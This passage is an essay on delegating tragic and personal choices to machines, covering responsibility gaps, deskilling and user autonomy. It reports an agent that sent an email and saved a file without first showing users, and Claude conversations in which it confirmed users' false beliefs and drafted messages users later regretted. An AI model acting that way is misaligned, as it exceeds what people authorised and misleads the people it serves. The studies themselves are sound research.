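The philosopher Lisa Tessman gives two reasons to think such conflicts are common. One is that people hold many values, such as freedom, equality and health, which no single scale can measure, so a gain in one does not cancel a loss in another. The other is that each person is unique and equally valuable, so the doctor cannot make up for one patient's death by saving someone else.

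Different values can lead to different choices between the two patients. Suppose the 50-year-old has a 40 per cent chance of surviving on the ventilator and would then live 25 healthy years, while the 80-year-old has a 70 per cent chance and would live six. A rule that maximises healthy years favours the younger patient, who can expect 10 such years against the older patient's 4.2. A rule that maximises survivors favours the older patient, and a rule that gives everyone an equal chance would have the doctor draw lots.

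Anyone who is sure that one of these rules is correct will see no dilemma. Danaher doesn't try to refute them. He thinks it is enough that most people find the values impossible to rank, or are unsure how to rank them, and so will still wonder whether they chose rightly. This explains why such choices are painful, but it gives much less reason to think that nobody should answer for them, because a doctor who wrongly believes she faces a dilemma may have overlooked a better option.

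### Three ways to cope

Danaher calls it *illusionism* when people deny that a choice is tragic. For example, people say they care about the climate but avoid thinking about it when they book a flight. Denial spares them distress and lets them act, since someone who dwelt on every moral claim they failed to meet might never decide anything. But it depends on avoiding the truth, and it may fail if the conflict keeps coming back.

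People can also delegate a choice to someone else. Danaher imagines two farmers who agree to divide a field fairly but disagree about what is fair. They go to an arbitrator and follow the ruling instead of their own views. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz thought legal authorities exist largely to provide this service. But whoever takes over such choices may suffer for it, and people who always delegate may lose the ability to make moral decisions.

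Danaher cites Facebook's content moderators as people who suffer in this way, because they look at traumatic material so that other users don't have to. In a review for Jotwell, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof extends the point to drone operators and people who check police video. However, moderators suffer largely because of what they watch. A program that screened the material would spare them that, even if a manager still answered for the rules it applied.

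The third strategy, which Danaher calls *responsibilisation*, is to make the choice and accept responsibility for it. Many people admire this, and making such choices helps a person develop moral judgement. But she may feel guilty whatever she does, and others may punish her even though every option was wrong in some way.

### A decider that does not suffer

A machine can choose between two patients without feeling guilty. But this helps the doctor who would otherwise choose only if people stop looking for someone to hold responsible. She is no better off if her hospital lets a program allocate ventilators and then blames her for following it. Danaher therefore wants people to accept beforehand that no human has a duty to make the choice or bear its moral burden. He thinks blaming someone afterwards would then be illegitimate.

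Danaher limits his argument to tragic choices. He thinks people should delegate one only when they are confident that the system is reliable and takes account of the competing claims, and that they should keep enough moral decisions for themselves to stay capable of making them. If machines could one day suffer over their choices, delegating to them would lose its special advantage. Danaher accepts that many responsibility gaps are bad, and offers his argument as a moderate correction to the usual view.

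In a ventilator shortage, a hospital could let the patients' own doctor choose who gets a ventilator, but she would have to abandon one person in her care for the sake of another. New York State's 2015 guidelines for a flu pandemic instead gave the choice to a triage officer or committee not involved in treating the patients, and provided for a lottery between patients with equal medical priority. This protects the doctor, but the triage officer might have to make dozens of these decisions in a week.

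Under Danaher's proposal, a program could replace the triage officer. Officials would first test its reliability and discuss openly whether the choices were really tragic and whether the program weighed the right things. The program would then allocate each ventilator, and neither the doctor nor an officer would have to think of a patient's death as her own decision.

Danaher's argument is much more convincing about blame than about *answerability*, which means having someone to explain a harm. Danaher cites a European Commission report on driverless vehicles that divides responsibility gaps into five kinds. After a harm, there may be nobody to explain it, nobody to blame or nobody to pay. Beforehand, there may be nobody with a duty to prevent it, or nobody who tries to become the kind of person who takes responsibility. The family of the patient who died may have no good reason to blame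 anyone, and a public fund could compensate them if the program had malfunctioned. But they would still have good reason to want an explanation, and someone would have to talk to them.

### Drawing lots instead

A lottery doesn't suffer either, and it is cheaper than a machine and easier to check. The legal scholars Ronen Perry and Tal Zarsky, whose work Danaher discusses, defend lotteries for cases where competing claims seem equally strong and time or resources are short. If three sailors are on a raft that can carry only two, they can draw lots without anyone judging whose life is worth most.

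Danaher agrees that public bodies should often use lotteries and adds that computers can run very large ones. But he thinks people often want a decision that weighs the competing claims. A health service dividing its budget between hospitals may have more to consider than anyone can hold in mind, and the hospitals' claims are rarely equal.

He is right that nobody should divide a health budget by lottery, but his reply weakens the case for decisions nobody answers for. When the claims are equal, a lottery does everything the machine could, and everyone can see that it favoured no one. When they are unequal, some allocations are better than others, so a program can choose wrongly. The choice may still be tragic. If a doctor can save either five patients or one, most people would tell her to save the five, even though the one left to die also had a claim to her help. But a doctor who saved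 the one would have to explain herself, and so should a hospital whose program made the same choice.

Asking a machine to weigh the claims may also lead back to a lottery. Most of the language models in the kidney allocation study chose random selection.

### The managers who chose the machine

Ezio Di Nucci thinks some responsibility gaps are worth having, but he argues in *The Control Paradox* (2021) that people who delegate a choice keep all their responsibility for the outcome. In an example Danaher adapts from him, hospital managers let a machine decide how much to spend on treating different illnesses, and something goes wrong. The managers would have been responsible if they had allocated the money themselves, and Di Nucci sees no reason why choosing to use a machine should change that.

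Danaher accepts that people can hold the managers responsible for their decision to delegate, but he denies that the managers must be as responsible for the allocation as if they had made it themselves. His first reason is that the two decisions are separate. The farmers can be right to go to an arbitrator even if the arbitrator then divides the field badly. But the farmers can ask the arbitrator for reasons, and the arbitrator is responsible for the ruling, whereas on Danaher's proposal nobody would be responsible for the machine's allocation.

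His second reason is that anyone who understands how hard tragic choices are should be slow to blame people for delegating them. That is a good reason to treat the managers leniently, but they can still explain what they did.

Finally, he argues that nobody should bear responsibility for the outcome of a tragic choice even when a person makes it, so the managers had none to begin with. If he is right, hospitals don't need machines to create a responsibility gap, because people could stop blaming doctors and managers for such outcomes. Danaher replies that the habit of blaming is strong and that machines might be disruptive enough to break it. The experiments about a bank suggest that machines could also strengthen the habit, but they concerned ordinary mistakes, and nobody seems to have tested tragic choices in the same way.

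Danaher therefore has the better case on blame, at least when every possible allocation would have cost lives. But the managers can always explain why they chose the machine and the factors they set it to weigh, so Di Nucci has the better case on answerability.

Mainz, Munch and Bjerring offer another reason to welcome some responsibility gaps. They argue that being responsible for wrongdoing can be bad for a person in itself, whether or not it distresses her. If so, even a manager who never feels guilty could gain something by delegating. But they treat this as one reason among others, and it has to be weighed against what the manager owes the people she harms.

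### Cover for people with something to hide

People could also call a choice tragic to disguise agency laundering, Rubel, Castro and Pham's (2021) term for hiding one's own part in a decision behind a machine. Danaher discusses their example of Facebook, whose advertising system had helped to spread anti-Semitic adverts. Facebook controlled the system and profited from the adverts. It promised to change its practices but cited the system's complexity to avoid responsibility for what had already happened.

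Danaher replies that if nobody ought to be responsible for a tragic choice, a person who passes it to a machine has no responsibility to launder. That is true only of choices that really are tragic, and people who want to avoid responsibility will insist that theirs are. Facebook's choice about whether to help people target adverts at anti-Semites, for example, was not tragic.

He also says people should establish openly, before they delegate, that the choice is tragic and that the benefits outweigh the loss of human agency. This is a better safeguard, but it works only if somebody answers for that assessment. He would also use social insurance funds to compensate people for serious, unexpected harm, much as many governments do for vaccine injuries.

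A choice can be tragic for the doctor and still be somebody's fault. If a health minister ignored advice to buy more ventilators, he helped to create the shortage, and he would find it convenient to describe each death as the result of a program's tragic choice. *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* raises the possibility that a whole society can be responsible, for example when an algorithm reproduces a bias in the English language. On that view, voters who preferred lower taxes to spare ventilators might share responsibility for the shortage.

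### Risk scores and the defence of opacity

Another objection is that machines make tragic choices harder to ignore, because programmers have to specify which claims count for more. The best-known example is COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to estimate how likely defendants are to reoffend. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica examined its scores for more than 7,000 people in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants with no new arrest within two years, COMPAS had rated 44.9 per cent of Black defendants as higher risk, but 23.5 per cent of white defendants. The company behind COMPAS replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups.

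Both sides could be right. Suppose a program assesses 100 people in each of two groups, and more people in group A would reoffend than in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who would reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| People the program flags as high risk | 60 | 24 |
| Flagged people who would reoffend | 40 | 16 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 67% | 67% |
| Share of reoffenders it flags | 80% | 80% |
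| Share of everyone else it wrongly flags | 40% | 10% |

A flag is equally likely to be correct in both groups, but people who would not reoffend are four times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B. If the designers reduced that share to 10 per cent in group A and still caught 80 per cent of reoffenders, 89 per cent of flags there would be correct, compared with 67 per cent in group B. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved in 2016 that a risk score cannot meet three common standards of fairness at once unless the groups reoffend at the same rate or the predictions are perfect.

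A judge who relies on intuition makes similar compromises without having to state them. Some defenders of algorithms welcome having to state these compromises, because doing so exposes hidden discrimination. But anyone who has to choose between standards of fairness may find it harder to deny that the choice is tragic or to feel free of responsibility for it.

Danaher concedes that machines can have this effect, but says designers can avoid it. A machine-learning system can combine many considerations without showing its programmers or users how much weight each one has. Danaher thinks this opacity, which most writers on AI ethics regard as a defect, can be an advantage in tragic choices, because people who cannot see the trade-off do not have to bear the burden of it. He admits that choosing between this relief and taking responsibility is itself a kind of tragic choice.

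This is the weakest part of his argument, because he also says people should delegate only if they are confident that the system deals properly with the competing claims, and that is hard to establish when the system is opaque. The program that underestimated how sick Black patients were would have been even harder to correct if nobody could have compared its scores with the patients' health. Ignorance may not bring much relief either, since students who imagined losing a baby felt no better when doctors decided without mentioning the alternative.

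Hospitals could get much of the benefit Danaher wants without an opaque system. A public body could set the program's weights, and auditors could check them and publish the results. The doctor would not have to score her two patients herself or know how the program had scored them, and the family could still get an explanation.

### Someone to bear the weight

The philosopher Christine Susienka argues in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026) that a person facing a life-altering decision deserves to have it made and communicated by someone who understands what it means for their life. In her view, a public body could explain a decision well and still treat the patient badly, even if an unbiased machine made the decision and human experts agreed with it.

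Her argument rests on *recognition respect*, the philosopher Stephen Darwall's term for the respect people deserve simply as human moral agents. A judge who sentences a man to life in prison shows him this respect when she takes his situation seriously, makes the judgement her own and feels its weight, whereas an official who reads out a program's sentence does not. Judges and doctors have duties to the particular people they judge or treat, and Susienka thinks they damage their own dignity as well when they pass those duties on.

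Like the critics of Rid and Wendler's predictor, she also objects to judging people by statistics about others. This objection is weaker, because doctors rely on such statistics too.

Her main argument opposes Danaher's, because she thinks the feeling he wants to spare the doctor is part of what the doctor owes the patient. She concedes that people might decide that using AI is the best option in some cases, and that someone from a group that courts have long treated unfairly might prefer an AI judge. She therefore argues for a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, with the public deciding which ones.

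Enoch's reply to Hills applies here too, since respect could hardly justify letting more patients die if a program clearly saved more than triage officers did. When the program is no better, though, respect is a good reason to let a person decide. Susienka also allows for machines as advisers, because she objects to people who report a machine's conclusion without endorsing it as their own.

Susienka doubts that having a person sign off on a machine's decisions is an adequate compromise, because overseers are under pressure to agree with the machine. Faas and colleagues say that oversight should not count as meeting legal requirements, such as those in the EU's AI Act, if it offers people only pseudo-choices that give them no real say.

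### Answering without harsh blame

Danaher's case for the responsibility gap rests partly on how harshly people blame those who make tragic choices, but people could also blame them less harshly. An essay in Kierkegaard's *Either/Or* contrasts modern tragedy with Greek tragedy, in which a hero such as Antigone partly acts and partly suffers what her family and fate have brought on her, so her guilt is ambiguous. The essay criticizes modern audiences for holding the hero wholly responsible for her downfall.

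*Moral Responsibility, Technology, and Experiences of the Tragic* (Coeckelbergh, 2010) applies this idea to engineering. After disasters such as the 2010 explosion on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, people usually want to hold an individual or a company fully responsible. Coeckelbergh objects that many people contribute to what a technology does, and none of them fully controls it or knows what will follow. He wants people to listen to how those involved experienced the events and to blame them less harshly, but he doesn't excuse individuals or companies from responsibility.

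This approach can give the doctor much of what Danaher wants for her. She would tell the older patient's family what she decided and why, and they and the hospital would recognise that she had no good option. This asks a lot of a grieving family, and she might still feel guilty, but the family would grieve even if a machine decided. Grossarth and Grunwald argue that tragedy is always something somebody experiences, and a program that allocates ventilators changes only the decider's experience, while making enough ventilators would remove the need to choose.

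### Whether the program should relieve the daughter

The daughter's choice can be tragic even if she is certain her father would have refused treatment. Under substituted judgement, she should follow his wishes, but she may still feel a duty to keep him alive. A better prediction of his wishes would not remove that conflict. The program could relieve her only if it took the decision away from her and she believed it was no longer hers.

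Danaher's proposal also depends on people like her brother accepting that nobody had to answer for the choice, and a hospital cannot make him accept that. If he thinks she let a computer end their father's life, he may blame her more than if she had decided herself.

Even if the program would relieve her, the hospital shouldn't use it this way. Danaher would let a machine decide only if people were confident in its reliability, and the early prototype predicts patients' wishes about as well as relatives do. Using it would take the decision away from someone who knows what the father's life meant to him, for little gain in accuracy.

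But his daughter does not have to make the decision. If she can't bear to, a doctor could listen to what she and her brother say about their father, consult the program, decide and explain the decision to both of them. Doctors made such decisions for the French parents, though some of those parents wanted more of a say. The doctor would carry the burden, as Danaher would point out, but could share it with colleagues and would not be deciding about her own father. If the daughter prefers to decide, the doctor can tell her truthfully that every option would have left her with something to regret.

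## What delegating does to the person who delegates

Letting a doctor make one painful decision may do a person no harm, but someone who habitually hands over decisions may become less able or less willing to make them. The philosopher Immanuel Kant, in *What Is Enlightenment?* (1784), thought that most people already lived this way. He called the inability to use one's own understanding without another person's guidance *nonage*, or immaturity, and blamed it mostly on laziness and cowardice. He wrote that it is comfortable to have a book do one's thinking, a pastor act as one's conscience and a physician choose one's diet.

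Kant also explained why people stay immature. The guardians who think for them warn them that walking alone is dangerous. He believed people would learn to walk after stumbling a few times, but that those who have never tried really are incapable at first, and may have grown to like their immaturity.

Kant accepted some obedience. He thought an officer on duty should carry out his orders, for example, as long as he may criticise them in public afterwards. He also thought a person may put off enlightenment for a limited time, but that giving it up altogether violates "the sacred rights of man."

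Kant was writing mainly about religion, and his example of the physician is less convincing than his example of the pastor. A patient who follows a doctor's advice usually lacks medical knowledge, not courage. By Kant's definition, immaturity is a person's own fault only if it isn't caused by a lack of understanding. So he gives no reason to object to someone who asks a machine for facts she could not find herself.

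### Feeling, freedom and ability

Delegating can weaken a person's *sense of agency*, the feeling of being the author of an action and its effects. It can reduce her autonomy, so that she lives less by her own values and reasons. It can also lead to *deskilling*, the loss of an ability because a machine now does the work.

Any of these can happen without the others. A woman who set up a monthly donation years ago may not feel that she is giving when the money leaves her account, but the gift still reflects her values and she could easily make one by hand. A compulsive gambler may play poker well and feel in control of every bet, yet wish he could stop. He has skill and a sense of agency but lacks autonomy. A sailor who relies on satellite navigation may forget how to steer by the stars, but she still goes where she wants and feels that she is sailing the boat.

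### Moral skill and practice

The philosopher Shannon Vallor fears that people could lose the ability to make moral decisions, much as factory workers lost their crafts to machines. *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (Vallor, 2014) builds on Aristotle's view that people become just or brave by acting justly or bravely. Someone who deals with a frightened patient or a dishonest colleague gradually learns what to notice and how to respond. If machines take over such situations, people may never acquire these skills, which they need to develop practical wisdom and a good character. Vallor's examples include automated weapons, social robots and new media.

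Brian Patrick Green, an ethicist who applies this idea to AI, expects people to lose skill at moral decisions unless they make an effort to keep it. Vallor thinks the technology could also improve people's moral skills, but she doubts that market and cultural forces favour this. In a later article, *AI and the Automation of Wisdom*, she warns that machine expertise, or something that only resembles it, will look like an attractive substitute for human wisdom in many jobs.

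Vallor's argument depends on how much practice improves moral judgement. Professional Go players improved after machines surpassed them, but they still had to choose their own moves. Practice can also make judgement worse. A judge who has sentenced thousands of people may have become wiser or merely callous, and a machine that pointed out inconsistencies in her sentences might help her more than another thousand cases. The argument is therefore strongest against machines that replace a person's moral judgement, and weaker against machines that help the person check it. Direct evidence on moral deskilling is scarce, and most of the research concerns other skills.

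### Delegation as a free act

Delegating can also be a way of exercising autonomy. In *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), the philosopher Gerald Dworkin discusses Odysseus, who wants to hear the Sirens without steering his ship onto the rocks. He orders his crew to tie him to the mast and to ignore him if he begs to be untied. By refusing to untie him, they go against what he wants at that moment but carry out what he decided when he could think clearly.

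People do this in ordinary life. In Britain, gamblers can use a service called GamStop to bar themselves from licensed gambling websites for a fixed period, and they cannot cancel the ban early. In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin offered customers of a Philippine bank an account that locked their savings until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen. Twenty-eight per cent accepted. After a year, savings in the whole group offered the account had grown by 81 percentage points more than in a comparison group.

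However, Odysseus knew exactly what the ropes would do. They enforced a decision he had already made, whereas a program with discretion makes new ones. A closer comparison is a patient who appoints her sister to make medical decisions for her if she can no longer make them herself. The patient cannot know what her sister will decide, but she knows her sister's character and has probably talked to her about illness. If she can have equally good reasons to trust a program, choosing to appoint it may be just as autonomous.

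Losing a skill can also do very little harm. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, a king objects that writing will make people forgetful. He may have been right, since few people now learn long poems by heart, but hardly anyone would give up writing to get that ability back. The person who loses a skill may even gain time for something she values more.

Sometimes a group needs to keep a skill that most of its members can do without. The United States Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars, then brought it back in 2015, partly because an enemy might interfere with satellite signals. Moral judgement is riskier to lose than most skills, because someone who has lost it may not notice when a machine makes a cruel decision, whereas a crew would probably notice that its navigation system had gone dead.

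### Less to do, less to feel

Psychologists often measure the sense of agency through people's judgements of time. In *Voluntary Action and Conscious Awareness* (2002), Patrick Haggard, Sam Clark and Jeri Kalogeras asked people to press a key that sounded a tone a quarter of a second later. People perceived the key press and the tone as closer together than they were. When a magnetic pulse to the brain made a finger twitch instead, people perceived the twitch and the tone as further apart.

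Bruno Berberian and colleagues used this effect to study automation in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (2012). In a flight simulator, they varied how much of the work the computer did, from very little to almost everything. The more the computer did, the longer participants judged the delay between an action and its effect, which the researchers took as a sign of a weaker sense of agency.

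That interpretation is open to question. Keisuke Suzuki and colleagues found in *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action* (2019) that people in virtual reality perceived a similar shortening when they watched a hand press a button and did nothing themselves. Time estimates may therefore partly reflect a belief that one event caused another. Even a perfect measure of the feeling of control would not measure control itself, as the experiment with the simulated delivery drone showed.

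A weak sense of agency can be dangerous in a pilot if it makes her slower to step in when something goes wrong, but it might be a relief for the daughter at the bedside.

### Endoscopists with the AI switched off

The best-known study of deskilling by AI concerns colonoscopy. In this procedure, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Programs that mark suspicious spots on the screen help doctors find more adenomas. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) asked what happens when doctors who are used to such a program work without it.

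Four Polish centres introduced such a program in late 2021 and then switched it on or off according to the date. A study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after. The nineteen doctors who performed them had almost 28 years of experience on average. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before the introduction and in 22.4 per cent of 648 afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

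The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used the program. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review published in October 2026, notes that the season, other trends or a change in the kind of patients could explain the fall. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, also warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

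The study's own figures suggest another explanation: the doctors were busier, and doctors who are short of time may miss more. Budzyń and colleagues counted 795 colonoscopies in the months before the program arrived and 1,382 in the months after, including those done with AI, even though they left out the first 100 at each centre.

It is also unclear how much the missed growths mattered. Doctors found advanced adenomas, the most dangerous kind, at almost the same rate before and after (0.062 and 0.063 per colonoscopy). If their skill did decline, they may mainly have become worse at spotting less dangerous growths. But the study included too few advanced adenomas to rule out a more serious loss.

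In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) found no such decline in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted how often the doctors found a growth of at least five millimetres.

| Doctors | Without AI, before | With AI | Without AI, afterwards |
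|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced (any adenoma) | 28.4% | Not part of the main comparison | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced (growth of 5 mm or more) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced (growth of 5 mm or more) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors seemed to keep some of their improvement after the AI was gone, but this remaining gain disappeared once the researchers allowed for differences between the patients. The result for experienced doctors contradicts the Polish study less clearly than it may seem to, because its confidence interval includes a fall of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the one in Poland.

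The studies also tested different things, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that doctors may regain any lost skill once they go back to working alone. If so, the Polish doctors may have got out of the habit of searching carefully without losing the ability. That would make little difference to a patient examined on a day when the AI was off, but a habit is easier to restore than an ability.

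AI may even help people who are still learning. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors trained with such a program did better colonoscopies later, though they compared only six doctors. Together, the studies give hospitals a reason to keep measuring how doctors perform without AI, but they don't establish that using it damages doctors' skills. Doctors who search for growths alongside a program also keep practising, unlike the supervisor of an automated plant.

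### Accepting a wrong answer

People can also stop thinking about a problem they are still able to solve. Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave (2026) call this *cognitive surrender* in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. In three experiments, they gave 1,372 people puzzles in which a wrong answer comes quickly to mind. In a classic puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

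Participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set to give the right answer to some puzzles and a wrong one to others. In the first experiment, when the chatbot was right, people with access to it scored about 25 percentage points higher than people without it. When it was wrong, they scored about 15 points lower. Using it also made people more confident, even after errors. Paying people for each correct answer and telling them how they had done improved their scores, but the chatbot still helped them when it was right and hurt them when it was wrong.

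Using the chatbot can still be rational. If people always consulted it as they did in that experiment, and it was right with probability x, access to it would change their average score by 25x − 15(1 − x) points, which is a gain whenever the chatbot is right more than 37.5 per cent of the time. People who trust a generally reliable program will therefore do better on average, as the delegation rule predicts. But they also make mistakes they would have avoided alone, and are less likely to suspect that they are wrong.

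The experiments were too short to show whether anyone lost the ability to solve puzzles. They also provide little evidence about autonomy, because a person who wants the right answer to a puzzle and accepts a wrong one has made a factual mistake without acting against her values.

### What people hand over to Claude

For evidence about autonomy, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, turned to 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's Claude in one week of December 2025. Two of the paper's four authors work for Anthropic. The other two helped to write *Gradual Disempowerment*, which concerns the loss of influence by whole societies. Here they study individuals, and define a person as *situationally disempowered* to the extent that:

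1. her beliefs about reality are inaccurate;
2. her value judgements are not true to her own values;
3. her actions, or those taken for her, do not fit her values.

Suppose a developer wants to clear a forest and a resident has to decide whether to object. A chatbot might wrongly tell her the land is only scrub. It might pressure her, without her noticing, into ranking jobs above wildlife when she really cares more about wildlife. Or she might understand the situation and know what she values, but let the chatbot write an objection that misstates her view.

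Sharma and colleagues count deference as disempowerment only if it leads to false beliefs, borrowed values or actions that don't fit the person's own values. Children defer to their parents, patients to their doctors, and adults sometimes choose to put themselves under another person's authority, without necessarily being disempowered. They treat deskilling the same way, so the sailor who can no longer steer by the stars has lost no power over her life. This agrees with Dworkin's point about Odysseus and is a good reason not to treat every user who asks a chatbot what to do as a victim.

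Transcripts seldom reveal what a person really values, so the researchers mainly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. One version of Claude discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a more capable version rated the rest from "none" to "severe". The most common severe problem was the potential for false beliefs, which appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000. In these, Claude might confirm a user's belief that the government was persecuting him. Severe cases in which people handed over moral judgements or personal actions were rarer, but each kind occurred more than once in 10,000 conversations.

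The rates were much higher in personal matters. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed at least moderate potential for disempowerment, as did about 5 per cent of those about health or society. The rate was below 1 per cent for software development, which made up about 40 per cent of all conversations. In some of the personal conversations, people repeatedly asked what to write to someone they were attracted to, and Claude wrote the messages, chose the emojis and told them how many hours to wait before replying.

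The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, the user seemed to have adopted a false belief, and in 0.018 per cent the user seemed to have acted against their own values. Some people who had sent messages drafted by Claude came back to say they regretted it, with complaints such as "it wasn't me".

In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a thumbs-up more often than average. So did conversations in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Conversations in which users seemed to have acted against their values were rated below average, probably because many of these users had come back to complain. Users may therefore give good ratings to conversations that harm them if they don't notice the harm.

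This matters because companies use people's preferences to train chatbots. Sharma and colleagues tested a *preference model*, a program that scores possible answers during training, on 360 invented conversations designed to elicit disempowering answers. Its scores neither clearly favoured such answers nor reliably discouraged them.

### How much a transcript can show

The measure of disempowerment potential doesn't fully match the paper's definition of disempowerment. Sharma and colleagues say that deference is not disempowerment, but their raters looked for people who handed many decisions to Claude. A woman who had thought carefully about her weaknesses and decided to let Claude plan her week could receive a high rating, even though she was acting on her own values. The paper's rates therefore measure how often harm could happen rather than how often it happened.

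The rarity of severe cases also makes the figures sensitive to mistakes. If the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors alone would produce a rate of 0.05 per cent, about two-thirds of the 0.076 per cent reported. When the researchers compared its ratings with human ones, more than 95 per cent were within one level, but on a four-level scale that can include rating a moderate case as severe. Claude was also rating other versions of itself, so it might share their blind spots.

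The researchers are more likely to have undercounted cases of actual harm than overcounted them. They looked at each conversation on its own, so they missed anyone who regretted a message but never told Claude. They found no case in which someone had clearly adopted a value judgement that was not their own, but a person whose values had changed without her noticing would have had no reason to complain. However, some users might have been playing a role or exaggerating.

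Problems seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in the conversations that users rated. Sharma and colleagues cannot tell whether Claude, its users or the kind of people who leave ratings had changed. Their study is good evidence that some people let chatbots make decisions central to their personal lives and that a few regret it. It can't establish how many people lose autonomy. Measuring that would require asking people about their values and following them for months.

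### Regretting a success

In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) asked twenty computer science students how they felt about using an AI agent called OpenClaw for five everyday tasks, including finding a payment deadline, comparing internship offers and sending an email to a professor. The paper uses *delegation regret* to mean the discomfort people feel when an agent does a job well enough but does more than they would have authorised.

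Students trusted the agent least with the email, rating their trust at 3.10 on a five-point scale, compared with between 3.80 and 3.95 for the other tasks. Their wish for the agent to ask before acting averaged 4.65 for the email and at most 2.85 for the others. All 20 students mentioned that the agent had sent the email without showing it to them first. One admitted telling the agent to send the email once it was written, but still thought the agent should have waited for a person to check. In the planning task, eight students were surprised that the agent had saved a file without telling them.

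The name may be too strong for what the students reported. They never rated their regret, and the researchers inferred it from written comments. The email also received the lowest score for success (3.70, compared with at least 4.30 for the other tasks), so some students may just have thought the email was poor. The professor was fictional, and everyone did the tasks in the same order.

The students objected much less when the agent checked whether an assignment was ready to submit than when it sent an email, although a mistake with the assignment could have hurt their grade. Pochampally and colleagues think this is because an email reaches another person and cannot be taken back, while the students could check the assignment before submitting it. The researchers admit that the tasks also differed in other ways. The student who ordered the email to be sent seems to have realised only afterwards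 what they had authorised, which suggests that people can understand a task without understanding how much power they are giving away.

### When delegation leaves autonomy intact

A person can govern part of her life through a machine without losing autonomy. Her own values must lead her to hand over the choice, and the machine's choices must go on serving them. That requires the following:

1. She chooses to delegate and has a real opportunity to refuse.
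2. She sets the machine's aim, or accepts it after thinking about it.
3. She has a roughly accurate idea of what it will do, how often it errs and what it can do in her name.
4. She can find out if it goes against her values and take back its authority, unless she has knowingly given up that power for a limited time or purpose.
5. She keeps the skills she needs to do all of this.

The gambler who bars himself from betting websites meets these conditions, because he knows what the ban will do and when it will end. The students did not fully understand what the agent could do in their names. A man whose chatbot has convinced him that his family is spying on him may delegate willingly, but he is wrong about what information the chatbot could have. The adults Kant described cannot judge their guardians, because they have never practised using their own judgement.

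None of the conditions requires a sense of agency, so the woman with the monthly donation loses no autonomy by forgetting about it. People can also lose most skills and still meet the conditions. A driver can forget the way to work, but she needs to recognise when her phone is taking her somewhere she doesn't want to go.

The conditions would be far too strict if people had to meet them fully for every choice. Nobody needs to understand how a program picks the next song. People should meet them more closely the more a choice matters to their lives and the harder it is to undo. But a person can delegate autonomously and still do wrong, because the conditions protect only the person who delegates, and the daughter's choice, for example, affects her father more than it affects her.

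### The conditions at the bedside

If the father had signed a form while healthy, knowing how the program worked, how often it was wrong and that the doctors would act on its prediction, he would have met every condition. That includes the fourth, because he would have knowingly given up the power to change his mind once he was unconscious. Since he signed nothing, following the prediction would not be an exercise of his autonomy.

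Whether the daughter can delegate autonomously depends largely on how the hospital introduces the program. If it is a strong default, she has no real opportunity to refuse. If the hospital asks her, she can delegate autonomously, provided that she accepts the aim of following her father's wishes, learns how the program reaches its answer and can still object before anyone acts on it. Removing the ventilator, like sending the email, is irreversible, so the hospital should tell her the prediction and wait for her to confirm it. She might find this painful, since she would feel more like the author of the decision. She could reasonably ask a doctor to confirm it instead, without losing any of her autonomy.

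If she tells the hospital to follow the computer's answer, whatever it is, and goes home, it is harder to say whether she has given up her autonomy. She may know herself well enough to be sure that she cannot bear to hear the answer. But if the technicians used another man's emails by mistake, she would have no way to find out, and her father would be harmed by the mistake.

She will probably face such a choice only once or twice in her life, so she has little skill to lose, but the hospital's doctors face it every month. If the program always supplied the answer, they might get out of the habit of asking families what a patient was like and noticing when a relative's account doesn't fit the prediction. They could keep in practice by talking to the family and writing down their own view before looking at the program's prediction.
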